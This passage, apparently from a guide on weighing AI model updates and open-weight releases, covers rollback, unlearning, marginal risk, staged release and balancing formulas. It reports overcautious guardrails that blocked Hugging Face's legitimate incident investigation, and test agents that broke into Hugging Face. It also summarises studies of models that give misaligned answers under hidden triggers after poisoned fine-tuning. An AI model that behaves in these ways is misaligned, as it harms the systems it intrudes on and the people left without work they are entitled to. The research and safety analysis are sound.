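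A clean test result can be misleading, however. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The repaired models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from GPT-4o without the fine-tuning. At that rate, an assistant that received a million such requests a day would give 4,100 misaligned answers a day.

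The hidden effect was larger when good and bad examples were in the same training set from the start. One GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which users in the training data ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data still appeared aligned on the usual questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question included a note about preparing materials for a class. The effect was barely visible in GPT-4o.

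Quick repairs may also not work for the reason people assume. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model so thoroughly that further training on risky advice had no effect. But they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They tested only one fairly small model, so this doesn't overturn the other results, but it is a reason not to promise users that a short round of corrective training has solved a problem.

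Restoring an old checkpoint removes a side effect of retraining in every situation, including those nobody thought to test. This is a large advantage over corrective training, which the company can trust only in situations it has tested.

### Losses from ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model behave worse even when the training examples are harmless. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless instructions made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In their own experiments, GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written text. Schreiber and Goldstein saw some decline even in models trained on secure code. They also cite a study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one common type of model.

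Such losses are easy to miss if the company only checks whether the new version reaches a pass mark. Suppose the old assistant refused 99% of harmful requests, the new one refuses 96%, and the pass mark is 95%. The new version passes, although it complies with four times as many harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that existing safety benchmarks have the same weakness, because they score a model at a single point and don't measure what a particular round of fine-tuning changed. The company needs to run both versions on the same questions and compare the results.

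### Whether unlearning removes anything

Suppose the company learns after the release that its assistant can explain how to turn a common medicine into a poison. It could try unlearning, which is retraining meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. The company would want the removal to be irreversible, but it will have trouble achieving that.

Unlearning should ideally leave a model as if it had never seen the material to be removed. The sure way to do this is to retrain the model from scratch without that material, which is too expensive for large models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes exact unlearning, which it describes as infeasible at this scale, from approximate methods. After approximate unlearning, it is hard to verify whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely stopped showing it.

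One way to test whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model is to fine-tune the model briefly on the removed material and see how fast the knowledge returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. With one unlearning method, a model's accuracy on the material it was meant to forget fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of fine-tuning on that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. Harsher or repeated unlearning sometimes caused permanent loss, but it then tended to ruin the model's other abilities too. They found only one case where the removal appeared to last without such damage.

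Fine-tuning that seems to recover unlearned knowledge may simply teach it again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned a model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The model recovered 88% of its accuracy from before unlearning, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored nearly all the removed knowledge by training on unrelated data. They also found that unlearning had reduced the models' general ability.

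Even perfect test results would not prove that retraining had removed a capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When both models were then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster.

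Training a new network, starting from random weights, on the outputs of the model that had undergone unlearning did work. The new network kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones about as slowly as a model that had never had them. This fits the earlier finding that hidden traits pass mainly between models with a shared base, since a network with random weights shares no base with its teacher. The method takes a great deal of computing, though a less demanding variant resisted relearning equally well with 60–80% of the computing needed to train from scratch on filtered data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes another approach, altering parts of the model's internal activity that relearning restores less easily.

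Hiding the knowledge may be enough if the weights never leave the company's computers, but the company has to test for it again after every update, because ordinary retraining can bring it back. Hiding it does not fix an open-weight release, because the company cannot change copies people have already downloaded, and anyone with a later copy can probably recover the knowledge.

### Replacing a model and keeping the old one

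Restoring a saved checkpoint is the only dependable way to undo what retraining did to a model. It can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice, and it becomes less useful over time. If the company has released three more updates since the faulty one, restoring the old checkpoint also removes their improvements, including any safety fixes. Many users will be used to the newer version by then, so the rollback will be another sudden change for them.

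The same difficulty arises when a developer replaces a model that works. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested because they had built their work routines around GPT-4o or grown attached to it. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, which was possible only because the company still had the weights. Users' attachment to a model doesn't show that it was good for them, especially one with GPT-4o's record of flattery. But an abrupt withdrawal still harms people who had no say in it, and the inventory should include that harm.

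In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment covers storage but not access, so users may still lose a model they depend on, though the loss remains reversible. Storing the weights costs very little compared with training a model. The main argument against keeping old weights is that somebody could steal them.

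### A checklist for retraining

Before it releases the medicines update, the company should be able to confirm four things.

1. It has saved a checkpoint of the current version, together with the standing instructions and settings that go with it, and has practised restoring them. OpenAI needed about a day for its rollback even though it had the earlier version at hand.
2. It has compared the old and new versions on behaviour that the update was *not* meant to change, such as flattery, truthfulness, refusals and any knowledge it had tried to remove. Some of the questions should resemble the training data in form, since that is where side effects can hide. Testers' impressions count as evidence here, even if no number supports them.
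3. It will release the update to a limited group first, and judge the results by something that the training did not reward. If thumbs-up clicks were part of the training, more thumbs-up clicks are no reason to continue.
4. It has named a person who can withdraw the update without asking anyone else, and has written down in advance what would make that person do it. Somebody has to be on duty at weekends too, because it was on a Sunday that OpenAI's problem became clear.

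## Whether a more reversible route gives the same benefit

Before comparing routes in the necessity step, the company has to make a testable prediction of what the update will achieve. The milder alternative is often the same model, released in a way that the company can still undo. A saved checkpoint is useful only while the company controls the copies that people use, which depends on how it releases the update.

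### Stating the benefit

"Better answers about medicines" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, among users who ask about combining two medicines, the share who get a correct and complete answer will rise from 80% to 90%. Pharmacists can check this by grading answers from both versions without knowing which is which. If the share doesn't rise, the update fails on suitability and the company doesn't need to continue the assessment.

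Next, the company should estimate how many people would get the right answer without the update. Suppose 1 million people a month ask such a question, so the update gives 100,000 more of them a good answer. If 60,000 of those people would have found the right answer in the leaflet or at the pharmacy, the update benefits 40,000 people a month. If the old version with a link to the leaflet would have helped 30,000 of them, only the remaining 10,000 are a reason to retrain the model.

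Published claims about benefits rarely consider whether a more reversible route would give the same benefit. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models. This doesn't show that Revolut needed published weights, because a cheap hosted model might have saved as much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the cost of one long test as about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Both figures use the developers' own prices for hosted access. Publishing the weights may still help indirectly, because it lets other firms host the same model and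 compete on price.

### Marginal risk

The company needs to make the same comparison for harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the result marginal risk: the risk that an open release adds to what people already face from closed models and older technology, such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier policy brief, which Kapoor and colleagues developed into six steps:

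1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe how much of this harm already occurs.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of what the release would add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, six were incomplete. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for software that searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, users could easily get around the guardrails, and many of the models could run on a phone.

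The first judgment rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but they need checking again because in April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore go out of date even if the model it describes never changes.

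The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds a year, and would commit 1,050 if the company hosted a new model and 1,300 if it published the weights. Publication adds 300 frauds compared with not releasing the model, and 250 compared with hosting it. The necessity step requires the second comparison because hosting was available. The company then has to say what benefit of publication justifies 250 more frauds. It also has to estimate how many frauds hosting would add, since, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the safeguards on closed models can fail too.

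They list several limits of their framework. It has no method for weighing marginal risks against benefits, or for accounting for the downsides of not releasing a model. It covers only threats that somebody has already thought of. It also can't make developers coordinate with one another, which is a problem for the next argument.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A developer may argue that releasing its model adds almost no risk because somebody else will soon release an equivalent one. This is sometimes right, because if people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects hardly anyone.

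Whether two models are equivalent depends on the task. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that the model found software flaws about as well as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic was restricting to vetted partners. In AISI's wider tests, it performed at the level of older Claude models. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, also had mixed results. Baptista and Chen report that, by the company's own unverified figures, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on turning flaws into working attacks, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. A claim in August 2026 that Mythos's abilities were about to become public anyway would have been roughly right about finding flaws but wrong about exploiting them.

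Timing also matters, because publishing a model before its equivalent appears gives attackers more time to use it. If the model would contribute to 50 serious attacks a month, publishing it four months early adds 200 attacks. Those early months may also be the most valuable ones for defenders. In Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. If Anthropic had published the weights because others would catch up anyway, attackers could have used the model during those months too.

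If a developer discounts its model's harms because a rival will soon release an equivalent model, it must also discount the benefits to be consistent. Users would soon get most of those benefits from the rival's model anyway.

The argument fails when every developer uses it. Suppose two companies have equivalent models. Publishing either one would lead to 100 serious attacks, and publishing the other as well would add none. Each company expects the other to publish, concludes that its own marginal risk is zero, and publishes. The 100 attacks happen, and both companies can say they added none. If each had waited for the other to publish first, there would have been no attacks.

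Developers can reach a similar result without predicting anything, by comparing each new model only with the latest ones. If every release is 5% more dangerous than the one before, none looks substantially more dangerous than what is already available, but after 15 releases the danger has slightly more than doubled. OpenAI relied on this kind of comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks and found it not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They add that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

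A company can use the replacement argument more honestly if it counts only models that people can already download as full replacements, and compares abilities task by task. If it expects a rival to release a model later, it should count the harm its own release would add in the months before then. It should also compare the new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of two years ago, so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

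Still, holding a model back becomes less effective as more organisations learn to build similar ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3, a leading model of 2020. The paper recommends preparing society for capabilities that will spread, for example by strengthening defences against attacks and planning how to repair damage. On this view, delaying a dangerous release mainly gives society time to prepare, and the delay achieves little if nobody uses that time.

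### The available routes

The company has options between releasing the model to everyone and not releasing it at all. The table compares six routes for a developer that still holds the only copy of the weights.

| Route | Benefit kept | What the developer can recall |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What its own staff gain | The model, but not actions it has taken on outside systems |
| Vetted testers | What the testers gain, plus evidence for later decisions | Their access, but not what they have learned |
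| Hosted access with some functions withheld | Most of it, minus what legitimate users lose | The model and each function separately, but not advice that people have followed |
| Full hosted access | Everything that doesn't require holding the weights | The model, but not completed actions or disclosed knowledge |
| Open weights | Everything, including private use and modification | At most, future downloads from sites that cooperate |
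| Delay | None for now, perhaps a better version later | Everything, but not the harm to people who needed the benefit sooner |

Vetted testers should normally use the model on the company's computers. Bernardi and colleagues mention that somebody leaked Meta's Llama model online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. After the leak, vetting no longer limited who could use the model.

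A developer can withhold some of a system's functions and still keep most of the benefit. For instance, the medicines assistant could explain prescriptions but leave the ordering to the user, which would remove one source of irreversible actions without making the assistant much less useful. Anthropic does something similar on a larger scale. Baptista and Chen explain that Mythos is its Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use it.

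A safeguard may, however, block legitimate users. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. A developer that withholds functions therefore needs a way to unlock them for legitimate users within hours, because a company under attack can't wait for a long application process.

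For the medicines update, publishing the weights fails the necessity step. The aim is to give patients correct answers, and hosted access does that equally well. The company could get around this by declaring that its aim is to make the weights public, since no other route would achieve that. To prevent this, it should always state the aim as a benefit to people.

For some users, hosted access does not give the same benefit as holding the weights. A hospital may be unable to send patients' records to an outside company, and some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights.

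### The dispute over open weights

The technology industry made its case for open weights in a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and repair faults, and that open models give more organisations cheap access without tying them to one supplier.

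According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Both sides have commercial interests. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia benefits from having many small builders, because they all need chips, while Anthropic's preferred remedies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

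In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees with only part of the letter. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His main objection is to the letter's claim about defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years.

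The break-in at Hugging Face supports the letter on this point, since open models helped the victim when closed ones would not. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the incident involved no open weights, so keeping weights private does not make a model safe. Keeping them private did, however, give OpenAI the option of deactivating the model everywhere, which the developer of an open model wouldn't have. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a reporter's account that OpenAI's chief executive told the press the company had permanently deactivated the model.

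GLM-5.3 is the hardest recent case for supporters of open weights. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks on software without human help, and that simple techniques often got past its safeguards. They acknowledge that defenders can use it too. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in one test GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

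Anthropic sells a competing product, so independent results are stronger evidence here. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. This supports Anthropic's claims about capability. But none of these tests measures the number of attacks on real victims, which the fourth step of a marginal-risk assessment would ideally include. That number could be lower than the tests suggest, because people defend real networks.

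AISI has tried to measure how long a closed developer can keep an advantage. It gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, plus longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released 4 months earlier on the short tasks, and like one released almost 7 months earlier on the long ones. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities matched those of a model from 4 months earlier. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

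A gap of a few months weakens the case for keeping a model closed indefinitely, since the capability will probably spread anyway. But it also gives defenders a few months to prepare, if leading developers don't publish their best models immediately.

Concentration of power is a different kind of objection, which better safeguards don't address. A developer can do everything in the table's last column to the people who depend on it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examined alternatives to open release, but Elizabeth Seger considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that only open weights can truly be the user's property. thezvi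 mentions a real case, in which US export controls temporarily shut down Fable 5. The inventory for a closed release should therefore include dependence on the supplier, which can be as hard to undo as the clinic's reorganisation.

However, the objection supports having good open models more than it supports publishing every leading model on its first day. A hospital can get most of the same independence from a model that is six months old. In cybersecurity, a six-month wait also gives defenders time to fix many of the flaws the model can find, so waiting reduces the harm and preserves much of the benefit. In biology, where defences may take years, a short wait might achieve very little, and the developer would need much better evidence that the model adds no dangerous capability.

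Hosting a model first also helps when the evidence is unclear, because publishing the weights can't be undone and the company can still do it later. Z.ai hosted GLM-5.3 first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access at the start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners. Two weeks may be enough to find serious flaws in other people's software, but it is probably too short for developers to fix them and users to install the fixes.

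### Running a staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and takes each step only if the last one went well. Whether the stages protect anyone depends on how many people each one includes, what would stop it, and how quickly the developer can withdraw the model.

The company can use the exposure formula to set the size of a stage. Suppose 10,000 people a day use the medicines update in the first stage, and the company needs 14 days to notice a harm and one day to withdraw the update, for a total exposure of 150,000 person-days. At the invented rates used in the inventory, the update would give 15 wrong answers about a dose, and one or two people would act on them. A full release with the same delays would produce 150,000 wrong answers. The stage has to last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. If wrong doses take two weeks to show up in complaints, three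 days without complaints don't justify widening access.

The company should write its stopping rules before the stage begins, because people who have worked on an update for months tend to find reasons to continue. For a severe event, such as a death that follows the assistant's advice, one case should be enough to pause the release. For common errors, the company should set the number of errors at which it will stop. Suppose the old version gives one wrong dosage answer per 10,000 person-days, so it would normally give 10 in 100,000 person-days. The company could stop if the update gives 16 over the same period. An update that is no worse than the old version would reach 16 by chance about 5% of the time, while one that is twice as bad would reach it about 84% of the time. If the results are missing or nobody has reviewed them, the company should keep the stage at its current size.

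To learn how long a real withdrawal would take, the company can rehearse one while the first group is still small, removing the update and timing how long it takes to return every user to the old version. The rehearsal should include cancelling actions the assistant has already started in outside systems. If the withdrawal takes three days when the plan assumed one, the next stage has to be smaller.

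US lawmakers have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to thezvi, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a hosted model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. Nobody could meet such a requirement for copies of an open-weight model, and the bill doesn't cover them.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a stage ends without a single severe event. This is good news, but it sets only an upper limit on how often such events happen. If each use has the same small probability *p* of causing one, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time comes from this equation:

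*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After one million uses without a severe event, the rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 severe events in a billion uses. An assistant that 100 million people use once a day reaches a billion uses in ten days.

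| People per day, one use each | Clean uses after ten days | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may well be zero. A company can still use it to judge how fast to widen access. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses as the last clean one, the record is still compatible with about 3*k* severe events in that stage. That means up to 6 events if the number of uses doubles, and up to 300 if it grows a hundredfold. Stopping the release at the first severe event lowers these numbers, but only if the company notices that event quickly.

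The calculation also assumes that the company detects every severe event. If it hears about only one in ten, the bound becomes 30/*n*, and a million uses with no reported severe events are consistent with up to 30,000 such events in a billion uses. The calculation assumes that early users resemble later ones, but vetted testers usually don't, since few of them are ill, confused or malicious. It also assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful because one model can repeat the same mistake.

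The company can also spoil the calculation by choosing when to start counting. Suppose the true rate is three in a million, and the company keeps running batches of a million uses until one is clean. Each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, so after 20 batches the chance of at least one clean batch is about 64%. Reporting only that batch would not show that the true rate is below three in a million. The company should fix *n* in advance and count every event, including those whose cause it believes it has since repaired. If the repair changed the weights, the count restarts from zero for the new version.

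A clean record from hosted use is weak evidence of what will happen once the weights are public, because it covers a model with its safeguards in place. People who download the weights can remove those safeguards or train the model further. Further training can add a lot of capability. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* has the same base as GLM-5.2 but more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting flaws, and its cyber capability grew faster than Z.ai expected. Newsroom America mentions a recent finding that no current method of making a model tamper-resistant withstands every attack. A developer should therefore test the most dangerous version that a determined user could make before it publishes the weights, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

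## Scoring harms against benefits

If no more reversible option gives the same benefit, the company still has to decide whether that benefit is worth the remaining harm. Lawyers, regulators and auditors have developed several methods for deciding this, which can lead to different conclusions from the same facts.

One version of the medicines update shows where they differ. Pharmacists' grading of its answers leaves no real doubt that it spares many patients a serious medication error. But the company's testers have found unconfirmed signs that it sometimes overlooks a combination of medicines that permanently damages the kidneys. The benefit is large and certain, while the harm is severe and irreversible but only plausible.

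### Alexy's weight formula

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) starts from a rule the German legal philosopher calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. Alexy was answering critics such as Jürgen Habermas, who held that judges have no rational standards for weighing and therefore do it arbitrarily or out of habit.

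Alexy replies that judges can at least sort harms into light, moderate and serious, and give reasons. In one German case, a court ordered the satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer it had called a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". The Constitutional Court regarded the damages as a serious interference with free speech. It found that "born murderer", which belonged to a series of jokes about people's names, was a moderate injury at most and so could not justify damages. But it found that calling him a "cripple" humiliated him seriously enough to justify them.

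To show the structure of such judgments, Alexy gives the three grades the values 1, 2 and 4. He adds an abstract weight, which is how much a principle matters apart from the case at hand (life outranks the general freedom to do as one likes), and a reliability, which is 1 if the factual assumptions are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. For a release, the formula looks like this:

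*score = (intensity of harm × abstract weight × reliability) ÷ (intensity of benefit × abstract weight × reliability)*

If the score is above 1, the harm outweighs the benefit and the release fails. A score below 1 passes, and a score of exactly 1 is a tie. The intensity of the benefit is how badly patients would fare without the update.

In the example, the harm and the benefit both concern patients' health, so their abstract weights are equal and cancel out. Both are also serious. The score is (4 × 1/2) ÷ (4 × 1), or 0.5, and the release passes.

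### The discount for uncertain harm

This result depends on the harm being uncertain. If the testers confirmed the kidney damage, the score would rise to 1. The formula conflicts with the precautionary principle here because it treats a lack of certainty as a reason to halve the weight of an irreversible threat.

In court, the discount often has the opposite effect. Alexy's example is a German judgment on the cannabis ban. The ban certainly restricted people's liberty, so that claim had a reliability of 1. The legislature's belief that only a ban would protect public health was plausible, so it had a reliability of 1/2. Even a serious danger to health therefore counted for only 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the Court could uphold the ban only if the restriction on liberty was no worse than moderate. The discount protected citizens because the state's justification was uncertain. With the medicines update,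 the company is sure of its justification and the harm to other people is uncertain, so the same arithmetic favours the company.

The effect can be much stronger. Alexy (2014), in *Principios formales*, splits reliability into an empirical part (what will happen) and a normative part (how much it matters), and multiplies the two. The lowest possible value is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. He finds this plausible, since reasons with so little support should hardly ever justify interfering with a right. But a serious harm with that reliability counts for only 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so a light but certain benefit outweighs it. Harms from new AI systems are often doubtful in both respects. Nobody knows how many users will stop phoning their pharmacist, and people may disagree about whether that is a harm.

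A defender of the formula can reply that the company has to discount doubtful harms somehow. Otherwise a rumour would weigh as much as a clinical trial, and keeping the old version has doubtful harms of its own. The discount is also fairly mild. Someone who multiplied harms by their probability would cut a harm with a 1% chance of being real to a hundredth of its size, but the basic scale never goes below a quarter. (Reliability should not be confused with frequency, though. A side effect that is known to strike one user in 100,000 has a reliability of 1, and its rarity has to come into the intensity.)

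Another reply is that the scale is too coarse. Alexy also describes a nine-grade version, which divides light, moderate and serious into three grades each, with values that double from 1 to 256. If the company grades the harm as very serious (256), because nobody can reverse it, and the benefit as at the low end of serious (64), because most patients recover from medication errors, the result is (256 × 1/2) ÷ 64 = 2, and the release fails. If it grades the benefit as moderately serious (128), the result is a tie. On the three-grade scale all of these are "serious", so the company would not notice that its verdict depended on the difference.

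The company could also change which side has to be certain. Under Alexy's second law of balancing, which the reliability terms are meant to express, the more heavily an interference weighs, the more certain its premises must be. If the release is the interference, one of its premises is that the kidney damage is rare or nonexistent, and the company can't be at all certain of that. The law then counts against a release that the formula allows.

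To apply this reading, the company could give an irreversible harm a reliability of 1 as soon as there is credible evidence for it, and lower the value only when further tests justify it. The update would then score 1, which is a tie. In Alexy's theory a tie leaves the choice to the legislature, but a company has no electorate, so it should probably decide ties in favor of the people who would bear the harm. This rule needs a minimum standard of evidence, because otherwise anyone could block an update by imagining a terrible harm.

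### A proportionality test for the AI Act's risk categories

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *AI Risk Assessment*, apply Alexy's formula to the EU's AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), mainly by area of use, and imposes heavier duties on the riskier ones. Novelli and colleagues object that the same system can be dangerous in one setting and harmless in another. They therefore start with a concrete scenario and, borrowing from climate risk research, describe what could go wrong, who and what is exposed, what makes them vulnerable, and which safeguards already exist.

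They then test whether the duties are proportionate to the scenario. The legal test was originally used this way, to judge a regulation rather than a release. They divide how much the duties interfere with the system's purpose by the importance of the values the duties protect, after multiplying each by an abstract weight. The grades are 1, 2, 4 and 16. For simplicity, they leave out reliability.

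Novelli and colleagues use the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The software serves public safety, which has a weight of 4, and the Act's strictest category scores the maximum of 16 for interfering with this aim. The competing principle, that criminal liability depends on culpability, has a weight of 4 and an importance of 4. The result is (4 × 16) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4. They accept results between 1 and 4, so the category just passes. If the importance were 2, the result would be 8 and the category would be too strict.

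The accepted range is more cautious than Alexy's cut-off at 1, because it allows a protective measure to sacrifice up to four times as much as it protects. This fits a British safety rule that Novelli and colleagues discuss, under which a business must keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice becomes "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement.

In the medicines example, the protective measure is withholding the update. With equal grades on both sides it scores 1, and restoring the reliability of 1/2 raises the score to 2. Both scores are acceptable, so the same judgments that let the release pass under Alexy's cut-off also justify withholding it under this one. How cautious the method is depends on the threshold someone chooses.

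Before this test, Novelli and colleagues assign a provisional category by combining severity with likelihood, and this step is much less cautious than the test. The lowest band of likelihood runs from 0 to 20%, and even a major harm in that band counts as "limited" risk, for which the Act mostly requires transparency. A company would also have to decide whether likelihood means the chance of harm to one user or to anyone among all its users. If 100 million people use an assistant each day and each has a one-in-10-million chance of receiving a fatal answer, about ten people a day will receive one, even though the danger to any one user is remote.

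### Severity under the UN criteria and HUDERIA

Human rights assessments usually prioritise harms by severity and treat likelihood as a secondary concern at most. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and related UN guidance in dividing severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). The kidney damage would therefore rank near the top even though nobody has confirmed it. But this ranking covers only harms, so the company can't use it alone to decide whether the benefit justifies them.

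Leslie and colleagues wrote their framework at the Alan Turing Institute as a proposal for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It includes an impact assessment called HUDERIA and, before that, a preliminary score for each possible harm, which is the sum of three numbers:

- **Gravity:** from 1 for minor or moderate harm to 4 for catastrophic harm, which includes death and irreversible injury.
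- **People affected:** 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to 1 million and 2 for more than that.
- **Likelihood:** from 1 for unlikely to 4 for very likely.

A total of up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. For the kidney damage, the company would add 4 for irreversible injury, 2 for more than a million users and 2 for a harm that is "possible". The total of 8 means very high risk, and the company would have to consult experts and affected people on whether it can reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

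The scope score stops rising at about the size where large AI systems begin. If the update damages the kidneys of one user in 100,000, expanding a trial from 2 million users to 500 million would raise the number of people harmed from 20 to 5,000, but the scope score would stay at 2 points. Each half point in the table represents a roughly tenfold increase in the number of people, so continuing the pattern would give 500 million users 3 points and bring the update's total to 9.

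Even then, the number of people affected would have limited influence on the score. Shrinking the release from 500 million people to a trial with 5,000 cuts the expected number of injuries from 5,000 to 0.05, but lowers the original score only from 8 to 6.5, which is still high risk. Leslie and colleagues deliberately gave numbers less weight than gravity and likelihood, so that a grave harm wouldn't look acceptable because it affects few people. They also intended the score only to show how thorough the later assessment should be, and left remediability to that stage, so it would be a mistake to use the score to decide whether a release is acceptable.

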